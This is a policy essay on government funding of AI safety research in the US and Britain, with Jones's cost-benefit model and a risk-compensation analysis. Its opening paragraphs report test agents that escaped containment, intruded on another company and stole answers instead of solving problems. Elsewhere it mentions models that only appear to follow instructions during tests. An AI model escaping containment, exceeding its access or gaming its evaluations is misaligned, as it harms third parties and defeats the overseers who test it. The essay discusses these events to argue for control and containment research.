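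Aaron Dorshow, who wrote that analysis for the advocacy group, argues that ordinary software repairs are not enough, because OpenAI's engineers had no faulty line of code to correct. Preventing a repetition requires a better understanding of why models behave this way. Dorshow argues that companies will not produce it fast enough, because competition pushes them to spend on more capable models and the research is very difficult. Dorshow therefore urges Congress to pass the Reliable AI Research Act and then fund larger programmes. The group cites the National Institutes of Health as a precedent, whose funding increased biotechnology patents without displacing private investment.

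The argument from competition is sound, and the break-in illustrates it. The harm was an externality, because OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the intrusion. The second argument is weaker, because difficulty alone does not show that a government would do better.

The incident also strengthens the case for some research more than for the rest. DARPA had already included containing agents in a list of challenges it published seven weeks earlier. OpenAI now has strong reasons to build better containment itself, since another escape could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. It has less reason to develop tools that would let Hugging Face or a government investigator reconstruct what the agents did without relying on OpenAI's account. Interpretability research might eventually explain why the models stole the answers instead of solving the problems, but a prize competition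 that began nine months after the bill passed would be a slow response to a problem that AI companies already have.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling on the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A company has little reason to slow its own work if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too, and no company can negotiate with a foreign government on behalf of the others. Public funding is therefore easier to justify for these tools than for many of DARPA's challenges. None of the original fifteen challenges is about controlling the pace of development. The second round's challenge on AI systems that do research comes closest, but it is about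 controlling those systems, and a well-controlled system could still speed up AI development.

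## Artificial intelligence: programmes in Britain and other countries

The American programmes pay outside researchers, mostly in universities. Britain does this too, but also runs a laboratory inside the government, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, studies their risks and gives grants. A second public body, ARIA, is spending £59 million on a programme that set out to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA changed the plan partway through because commercial AI models improved faster than it had expected.

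### A laboratory inside the government

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. For comparison, NSF's focused programmes on trust in AI received about $20 million a year, or roughly £15 million. AI companies let AISI examine leading models before release. DSIT (2026), the science department that housed AISI at the time, reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

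The £66 million covers both testing and research, which are hard to tell apart, and AISI gives no separate figure for either. Of the seven research areas AISI lists as examples, four mainly concern how large a danger is, such as how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks or how well companies' safeguards prevent misuse. The other three at least partly concern how to reduce a danger: making systems behave as intended, controlling those that do not, and making society more resilient. Checking whether a model due out next month can help a hacker is product testing, while inventing the check or finding out why a safeguard failed is safety research. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, which helps different groups get comparable results, as the gold particles measured by NIST did for nanotechnology laboratories.

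AISI checks companies' claims about their products, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does through confirmatory research, but it is not a regulator and cannot refuse a licence. It sees unreleased models because companies have agreed to show them. Its parent department, DSIT, also promoted the industry, setting up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million to back British AI firms. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promotion and safety. The conflict of interest is milder at AISI because its staff can publish an alarming result without having to defend a permit they granted, but they still work for ministers who want the industry to grow.

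### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's largest grant scheme is the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025. According to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, each project must address one of two questions. The first, which corresponds roughly to control, is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to. The second, which corresponds roughly to alignment, is how to design systems that do not try to take such actions.

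The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* and *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* list the unusual mixture of backers who provide the money.

| | At launch, July 2025 | Added by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | Over £15 million | About £12 million more |
| Public and research bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
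| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. The announcements do not list the other backers' individual contributions, so they do not show how much of the fund is public money.

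In the earlier example of five firms, each would rather let the others pay for shared safety research, but four large companies have contributed to this fund. Mia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, explained that no organisation would solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions. The sums are also small for companies of this size, which probably gain some goodwill. Some politicians worry about such ties between companies and public research. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned ARIA's independence in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), after ARIA's own chair took a role at Anthropic.

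Even the first £15 million was a large sum for this field. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent roughly $12 million (£9 million) on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets before outside experts reviewed the full proposals. In February 2026 it announced 60 winners in eight countries. It funded at most 7.5 percent of all applications, but about 59 percent of those it shortlisted. The average grant was around £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at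 that average would have cost about £18 million more. Some were presumably weaker, but AISI had already judged them promising enough to help develop.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which matter because few university groups can afford experiments on large models. Each team can get advice from an AISI researcher, and private investors may fund work that could become a product. Private investment will do little for research whose results nobody can sell, so the case for public money is strongest there.

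The Alignment Project takes applications from researchers around the world, whereas AI Forge requires project leaders to be US citizens or permanent residents. But the Alignment Project's future is no more certain than AI Forge's. In February the government promised a second round that summer. By August the AI Security Institute (AISI) was telling applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

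### What the grants pay for

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. The system tracks the source and reliability of information on the web so that the model can separate fact from opinion. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, though this helps only if the messages reflect how the system reached its conclusion. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but a public funder has to manage them openly.

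Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues are using the economics of rules and incentives to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember. A human negotiator who learns a supplier's secret costs cannot promise to forget them before dealing with a rival. A developer could build an AI negotiator that does forget, which might make the supplier willing to share more. The team wants to find out when such designs make AI behave better and how much less useful they make it.

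At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can produce a model that scores well, and developers cannot predict which one training will find. One such model might follow instructions, while another only appears to during tests. Silverstein and Ganguli's method, Energy Conserving Descent, makes the outcome follow a known probability distribution. If researchers could calculate that training would produce the model that follows instructions 70 percent of the time, they could look for changes that raise the figure. Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a larger scale and see whether its predictability gives them practical control over the outcome of training.

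Silverstein and Ganguli will also study whether a technical change can make training faster and improve performance, which any AI company would want. An auditor applying the strict standard GAO used for nanotechnology might count only part of this project as safety research. AISI is deliberately funding a wide range of projects, in line with Arrow's case for early variety. It announced the winners too recently for anyone to judge that choice fairly by their findings.

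AISI has two smaller schemes. The Challenge Fund gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project and is worth £5 million in total, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money. This is a sensible guard against crowding out other funding, but it relies on applicants to say whether their research would happen anyway, and they have an incentive to say that it wouldn't.

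The other scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, gave up to £200,000 each to 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the projects, most of which concern AI's effects on the institutions that use it. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them, as crash investigators do in aviation. The government's Health and Safety Executive is taking part in a project on AI in high-hazard industries.

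### Proving that an action is safe

Testing can reveal an AI system's failures, but only in the cases that testers think to check. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, favours provable guarantees because a solution has to hold up under optimisation pressure. A capable system pushing hard towards a goal may find a case that the testers missed.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024. ARIA planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, and wanted safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

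The method needs a world model, a specification and a certificate. The world model is a mathematical description of whatever the AI system will act on, including what is uncertain about it. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and might limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The certificate is a proof that the AI's plan meets the specification in that world model. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI can search for the proof and a small, trusted program can check it. The gatekeeper lets the plan go ahead only if the proof is valid.

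In an invented example, a reservoir overflows at 10 metres, and in the world model rain adds at most 1 metre an hour. An AI system controls the release of water, and its designers want to show that the hourly level never passes 10 metres. The proof has two cases. If the level is 9 metres or less, an hour of rain cannot take it past 10. If the level is between 9 and 10 metres, the AI always releases at least 1 metre an hour, so the level cannot rise. The checker has to confirm only these two cases, instead of simulating every possible storm.

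When chance is involved, a certificate can take the form of a danger score *V* for every possible state of the system. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. It follows that

*P*(ever reaching a harmful state) ≤ *V*(starting state)

A system that starts with a score of 0.001 therefore has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing the harm. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. A team led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham is working on such certificates, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

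The guarantee applies only to the world model, which may differ from the real world. If a storm that the model doesn't allow for adds 2 metres in an hour, the reservoir overflows even though the proof is valid. The Atomic Energy Commission's computer programs had the same weakness. A reservoir is easy to describe, but nobody can list everything that might happen after a chatbot advises a million people, so the method suits power grids and software far better than conversation.

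### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA originally divided the programme into three parts: building the languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs, training AI systems to use these tools, and applying them to real problems. In June 2025 it invited teams to compete for the second part, which had a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). This was 31 percent of the whole programme's budget and was to go to a single team.

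ARIA cancelled the competition that autumn, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon be able to do much of what the specialised team was meant to make possible. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

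ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then cancelled a planned second phase of the applications work, on physical systems such as energy grids, and chose to concentrate on cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, gives a second reason for the new direction. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she writes that countries have become less likely to agree in time on a system of gatekeepers. She adds that the original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper cannot protect the public from a dangerous model that anyone can use directly.

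The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and control systems that come with proofs of correctness. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall (a program that filters network traffic) with a proof that it works as specified. Power grids and water systems increasingly rely on the open internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. About a decade earlier, a DARPA programme had shown that formally verified software could resist attack. Its leader, Kathleen Fisher, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. The new funding call also pays teams to attack the verified systems, which helps check whether the specifications left something out.

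If AI writes both the program and the proof, people still have to make sure the specification describes the right behaviour. Ammann therefore wants part of the money to go to tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases to human reviewers, and part to research on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Cancelling the competition was probably the right decision. The £18 million would have crowded out private spending by paying for abilities that companies were about to develop with their own money, and ARIA found this out before it signed a contract. The agency's rules made the decision easier. According to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), it does not try to spend up to its limit, and in that year it spent £152 million of an authorised £184 million. The cancellation did hurt the teams that had spent months preparing bids.

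But the programme also gave up part of its original purpose. The gatekeeper was meant to make powerful AI itself less dangerous, whereas a verified firewall is mainly a defensive technology. The firewall may be more achievable and more urgent, but it does not show how to make the AI system that wrote it trustworthy. Research on that problem now depends more on the Alignment Project.

The tools may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them for training, because a proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat. A model can pass a set of software tests by handling only the expected cases, but a proof has to cover every case. Such training could make models program more honestly, and would also make them better at programming. ARIA is releasing the tools as open source, so companies will get both benefits for free.

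The original applications teams did finish some useful work. One group, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important uses of its work to come after that, from people outside the programme.

### Scaling Trust

Alex Obadia, who directs a second ARIA programme called Scaling Trust, wants AI agents to be able to coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims securely on behalf of the people they represent. Suppose a hospital's agent buys medicine from a manufacturer's agent. The hospital wants proof that the medicine is in stock, but the manufacturer does not want to reveal its whole inventory. Encryption protects messages between computers, but it cannot show that the medicine is in the warehouse. ARIA wants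 to extend this kind of security to the physical world.

DARPA's list for AI Forge includes the related problem of protecting a group of agents when an attacker controls some of them. Companies have commercial reasons to solve parts of this problem, but less reason to develop methods that work equally well with a competitor's agents. That weaker incentive is the better argument for public funding. Scaling Trust was still taking applications in September 2026.

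### The October 2026 plan

On 24 October 2026 the British finance minister, John Healey, announced an AI spending package ahead of the Budget. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put the total at more than £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items under AI security.

| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
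|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing new AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats; disease surveillance; medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents that defend against cyberattacks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
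| *Total* | *415* | |

Only AISI's £120 million goes mainly to finding out how AI itself can cause harm and how to prevent it. The other three items fund the use of AI to defend against hackers and diseases. These defences may become more necessary as AI makes attacks easier, but building a tool that finds weak points in a water company's software is not research into how AI itself fails. A minister could fairly call the package £415 million for security, but calling all of it AI safety research would repeat the mistake in the American nanotechnology figures. The strictest count would also leave out the part of AISI's money that pays for routine testing.

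The extra £120 million would add £30 million a year, or 45 percent, to AISI's current annual budget of £66 million if spread over four years, and would nearly double the budget if spread over two. The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, twice the £100 million from the government. The credits probably cost the companies less than the same amount of cash, and they tie the laboratory's work to those companies' products.

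Twelve days earlier, the Cabinet Office had promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to support AI verification, meaning ways to check claims about how a company developed and tested a system. The tools that AI company employees asked the US government in July to back would depend on such methods. The Cabinet Office gave no amount and said details would follow in the coming months. It also announced work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

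### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia have joined the Alignment Project through their AI safety institutes. Canada joined at the launch, together with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Smaller countries can take part cheaply this way because AISI had already set up the expert reviews and arranged the computing.

Governments usually have an incentive to free-ride on published research, but those that contribute to the fund get additional benefits, such as contact with AISI's researchers and perhaps some influence over what the fund supports next. Britain has accepted that some of the money will go to laboratories abroad. This makes sense if the aim is to get the research done, because the best team for a given problem may not be British, but it is hard to justify as industrial policy.

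## How much public money AI safety research could justify

The world spends about $700 million a year on AI safety outside the AI companies, and an unknown amount inside them. The $700 million figure is uncertain because funders differ in what they count as AI safety. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has calculated that the United States alone could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars. His result depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

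### What is spent now

Philanthropic grants are the easiest funding to count. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives best guesses for the main funders.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
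| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 |
| *Total* | *541* | *1,780* |

These totals omit two small funds with about $13 million between them. They count some money twice because one funder gives it to another, which passes it on. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving includes only the grants it has made public. The digest's 2026 figure for Longview is double the $177 million by which Longview's published total rose in the first half of the year. Much of the money pays for things other than research, such as training courses and policy work. The OpenAI Foundation's share covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

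*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field on LessWrong, gives a much lower total because it counts only individual grants with a documented source and leaves out donors' overall totals and pledges. It finds $764 million since 2005, including $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. The funder bulletin attributes more than that $335 million to Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone. The largest category, at $326 million, is field-building, which includes fellowships, new organisations and other support for the field. The history also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this may be true only of the grants it could document.

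The public programmes described earlier come to roughly $130 million a year. That is the sum of the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million (which also pays for testing), a year's share of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and the about $20 million a year that NSF was spending on programmes focused on trust in AI. A looser definition would add NSF's ordinary grants on robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. If those grants made up 10 to 15 percent of all NSF's AI research, as they did in the sample from its computing directorate, the public total would be about $190 million to $230 million a year.

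Company spending is the largest gap in the data. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* attributes 40 full-time technical safety staff to Anthropic, 30 to Google DeepMind and 15 to OpenAI. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, a figure chosen for illustration, the three companies would spend $85 million a year, excluding computing. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) likewise thought that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But the headcounts are rough estimates from public information, and a company can spend far more on computing for an experiment than on the people who run it.

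### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies it to the danger that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person (0.01 × $10 million), more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP per person. Jones gives the approximate figure as 5 percent.

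Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that the country may not have given up the right amount. The calculation does not depend on the welfare of future generations, so someone who cares only about people alive today can accept it.

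The $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk. Removing only a tenth of the risk is worth $10,000. Jones therefore built a model in which people choose how much to spend, knowing that the money may not remove all of the risk.

In the model, a person has income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending on reducing the risk, *x*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

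*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending on safety lowers consumption today and raises the chance of survival.

The outcome depends mainly on how fast δ falls. If *s* is the share of GDP that society spends each year for *T* years, Jones's formula for the risk is equivalent to

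δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(*Ts*)]

The starting risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of this avoidable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove.

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP over the decade. Each year's worth halves the avoidable risk, so about a third of it remains (0.5^1.58 = 0.33), and the total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

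| Change from the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5 |

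AI safety research justifies the largest budgets when spending on it is moderately effective. If the spending achieves little, it is not worth much, and if it achieves a lot, society needs less of it.

Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including starting risks from zero to 2 percent. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 13 percent. These shares reflect the ranges Jones chose and are not the odds that spending is worthwhile.

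The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small, when little of it is avoidable, or when money does little to reduce it. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, it is zero if the starting risk is 0.1 percent, or if either the avoidable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). That is about 170 times the total the philanthropic funders expected to give worldwide in 2026. Jones told Gilson in an interview for Stanford that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

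### A problem with the model's units

The model's results do not fit the simple calculation that Jones starts from. With GDP at $85,000 a person, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. By this calculation the spending is not justified, because it costs about four times what the benefit is worth.

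The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption (180 before adjusting for age), but the model treats ten years of spending as costing the same as one. Correcting this means dividing the value of life in the model by ten. In the equation for the best budget, that has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten, so the corrected results follow from Jones's own. At a starting risk of 1 percent, the best budget becomes zero, because Jones finds that a risk of 0.1 percent justifies no spending. At 5 percent, it becomes 8.3 percent of GDP, the figure Jones gives for a risk of 0.5 percent.

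The claim that most scenarios justify at least 1 percent of GDP is therefore weaker than it looks. With the correction, the best budget would probably be zero in most of the simulations with risks up to 2 percent. Large budgets are justified only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, but researchers have no proven ability to forecast extinction.

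### What the calculation means for research

Jones's total covers every way of reducing the risk, not only research. It would include output lost by developing AI more slowly, just as lost output counted during the pandemic, along with vaccine stockpiles, better computer security and the cost of enforcing international agreements. A total of 5 percent of GDP would therefore not mean that laboratories could use that much.

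Research also costs far less than the programmes in the simulations, so it is better to compare its cost directly with the value of the lives it could be expected to save. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A $1 billion research programme therefore pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Under Jones's baseline assumptions about mitigation in general, the first $1 billion lowers that chance by only about 1 in 9 million, so research would have to be roughly two and a half times as effective per dollar as mitigation in general.

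This is a low bar, and many people who work on AI safety would say their field clears it easily. But no one can measure a change of 1 in 3.4 million in the chance of something that has never happened. A ministry could use the same arithmetic to defend any project, even a useless or harmful one, by assuming it has a tiny benefit. The calculation is a good answer to someone who thinks the danger is too unlikely to deserve any money, but it doesn't help a ministry choose between a grant for interpretability and a grant for control.

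The benefits of preventing ordinary accidents are easier to estimate than those of preventing extinction, because ordinary accidents happen often enough to count. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries compete over the long run for the net benefits of AI, which are its gains minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles recurring accidents well could overtake the one that first built the best systems. Jackson mainly recommends resilience, which includes much besides research, but the same reasoning can be used to estimate how much damage research must prevent to justify its cost. If AI accidents and misuse cost a country $50 billion a year (an invented figure), a research programme costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent 2 percent of the damage. A government could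 eventually check this threshold against insurance claims and accident reports, which it could not do with a threshold for extinction.

### A third of the research budget

Some researchers have proposed a fixed share of spending instead of an amount based on costs and benefits. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. It called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

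A share of AI spending has some advantages over a fixed sum. It grows as that spending grows, and a company or ministry can adopt it without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. But it does not depend on how much useful work is available, and a funder can meet it by relabelling projects, as the American nanotechnology figures showed.

A third of the nearly $800 million NSF was spending on AI research would have been about $265 million, more than ten times what went to its focused programmes. The American and British programmes that followed set budgets in dollars and pounds rather than as a share of AI research spending. The Federation of American Scientists asked for only 5 to 10 percent of agencies' AI research money.

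In July 2023, before the *Science* paper, OpenAI made a similar promise. It said it would give 20 percent of its computing power over four years to a team working on how to align AI systems more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

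### When safer methods lead to riskier systems

Jones's model and the one-third proposal both assume that more safety research reduces risk. That may not hold if better safety methods lead developers to build or release systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe have modelled this trade-off between safety and performance.

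As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each unit of an AI system's capability adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, and a developer has chosen 5 units. Research then halves the risk per unit.

| | Risk per unit | Units of capability | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 2% | 5 | 10% |
| After it, if the developer changes nothing | 1% | 5 | 5% |
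| After it, if the developer moves to 8 units | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| After it, if the developer moves to 12 units | 1% | 12 | 12% |

At 8 units the developer has used up three-fifths of the safety gain, but the public is still safer than before. Above 10 units, the public is in more danger than it would have been without the research, as it is at 12. If research halves the risk per unit, total risk falls as long as capability less than doubles. More generally, total risk falls when capability grows by a smaller factor than risk per unit shrinks.

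Which outcome follows depends on why the developer stopped at 5 units. A developer that weighs profit against accidents will keep adding capability until one more unit earns no more than the accidents it is expected to cause. In symbols, it stops where

*B*′(*q*) = *L* × *r*

where *B*′(*q*) is the profit from one more unit at capability *q*, *r* is the risk per unit, and *L* is the part of the damage that the developer itself would have to pay for. Research that halves *r* halves the right-hand side, so the developer moves up to the level of capability where an extra unit earns half as much as before.

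If extra capability soon stops being useful, that level is close by and total risk falls. For example, a program that sorts post earns little more by becoming more capable. If each further unit of capability earns almost as much as the last, that level may be far away and total risk rises. This could happen in a race for a market where the best system takes most of the customers, because a small lead is worth a great deal however capable the systems already are.

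The response also depends on whether danger was holding the developer back. If *L* is close to zero because the developer expects never to pay for the harm it causes, the accident rate has little effect on its decision. It builds the most capable system its chips and engineers allow, and safety research lowers the risk without changing its plans. The same is true where a law or a shortage of chips limits what the developer can build. A cautious company that has held back a system until it could control it is much more likely to release it in response to a new control method. Safety research may therefore be most likely to backfire among the developers who take accidents most seriously, though they also start from a lower risk.

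People can be better off even when total risk rises. Drivers with good brakes travel faster, and some prefer the extra speed to the extra safety. If a developer paid for all the damage it caused, it would move to 12 units only when the extra capability was worth more than the extra accidents. When most of the damage falls on other people, they may not benefit from the trade, and no one would benefit if an accident killed everyone.

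The subject of the research also matters. A better way to contain an AI agent lowers the risk per unit and encourages the response in the example. A better test may have the opposite effect if it shows that the risk per unit is 4 percent when the developer had believed it was 2 percent. Some safety research also directly makes systems more capable, which can push a developer past the dividing line even if it never decides to take more risk.

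Developers have responded this way before. After experiments demonstrated a safety margin in reactors, owners could use part of it to raise their plants' power. Recombinant DNA researchers who used a weaker bacterium could often work in a less secure laboratory. Rules limited how much of the safety gain each response could use up, so neither made the work dangerous again.

Supporters of AI safety research can reply that governments should pair it with rules in the same way. In the example, a rule that total risk may not exceed 8 percent would let the developer go up to 8 units, so the public and the developer would share the benefit of the research. Such a rule requires a way to measure the risk, which is a reason to fund measurement early. Otherwise, the methods that make AI systems safer to use may arrive before anyone can enforce a limit.

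A tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, would be a weaker form of control. Jones suggested to Gilson that such a tax could fund safety research. It would also make capable AI more expensive to build, which would discourage some of the extra building that the research might encourage. Chips used for safety experiments would cost more too, unless the government exempted them or paid the difference.

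### How fast the field could use more money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that in 2025 there were about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers and 500 people in related non-technical work such as policy. The figures come from searching for organisations that work on AI safety and using their websites to estimate how many of their staff were relevant. The number of technical staff had been growing by 21 percent a year, which doubles it in a little under four years.

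The true number of AI safety researchers is probably higher than the analysis estimates. An academic in the field pointed out in a comment that many people do safety research in ordinary university departments without belonging to a safety organisation. The analysis also counts 50 technical staff at the AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100. Some small errors inflate the total, such as including one organisation twice.

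Even if the field is twice as large as that, funding is now growing much faster than the number of people. The philanthropic funders expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. When budgets grow faster than the supply of trained researchers, some of the new money raises salaries and some goes to projects funders would previously have turned down. If a government hires a researcher away from a non-profit at a higher salary, it spends money without adding any research.

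If a government spent another $1 billion a year and each researcher cost $500,000, including equipment and support, it would need 2,000 more people, over three times the field's technical workforce in 2025. At 21 percent growth a year, the field would take seven or eight years to add that many. Researchers from neighbouring subjects could fill some of the gap sooner, since much of the work needs skills that other machine-learning specialists already have. Funders could have spent tens of millions more immediately on shortlisted projects that Britain's Alignment Project turned down, but those projects are not evidence that they could have spent billions.

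Training researchers takes years, so a government that expects to need a much larger programme later can fund doctoral places, fellowships and permanent university posts now. These produce few results at first. If the most dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, however, most students who start today will finish too late to help, and retraining experienced researchers is a better use of the money.

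AI systems can do some of the research, which eases the shortage of people but increases the demand for computing power. Gan, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations for a paper on safety research. Funders may therefore be able to pay for more experiments even when they cannot hire another hundred researchers.

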